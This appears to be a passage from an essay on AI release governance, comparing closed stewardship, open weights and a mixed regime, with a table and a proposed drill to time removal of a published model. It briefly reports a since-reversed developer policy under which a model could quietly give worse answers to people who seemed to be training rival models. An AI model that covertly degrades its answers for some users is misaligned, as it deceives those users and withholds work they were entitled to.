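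Closed models have the opposite problem, because a developer's bad decision can make the model worse for its users. Konwinski recalls that Anthropic adopted a policy in June that could quietly make answers worse for people who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed it after criticism. Nobody could have degraded a copy running on a customer's own computer this way.

Under a mixed regime, developers would keep their most capable models closed while outsiders tested them and defenders prepared, then publish those that passed. Companies that ran the published models for customers would have to monitor them for abuse.

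| | Stewardship | Open diffusion | Mixed regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can detect a mistake | The company and the outsiders it admits | Anyone who can study the weights, though nobody sees all the use | Independent testers first, then anyone |
| Who can correct it | The company, for all users at once | Each user, for their own copy | The company before publication; afterwards, hosts for their customers and users for themselves |
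| Who can reverse a release | The company or its government | Nobody | The company or government, until publication |
| Mistake that is hardest to undo | Wrongly refusing people or cutting them off | Publishing a dangerous ability | Ending the delay too early |

The mixed regime gives people more chances to catch a dangerous release and lets users keep a copy that no company can take away. It also needs more institutions than either of the others. They have to run the tests, decide when a delay should end and check the hosts, and each could be slow or come under the influence of the companies it supervises. If a rival in another country publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, much of that work will have delayed open access to those capabilities by only a few months.

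Regulators could hold a drill to find out how much control remains after a model is published. They would pick a harmless published model, tell the main hosts to stop offering it, and time the removal. A week later, they would count the copies they could still find and run.
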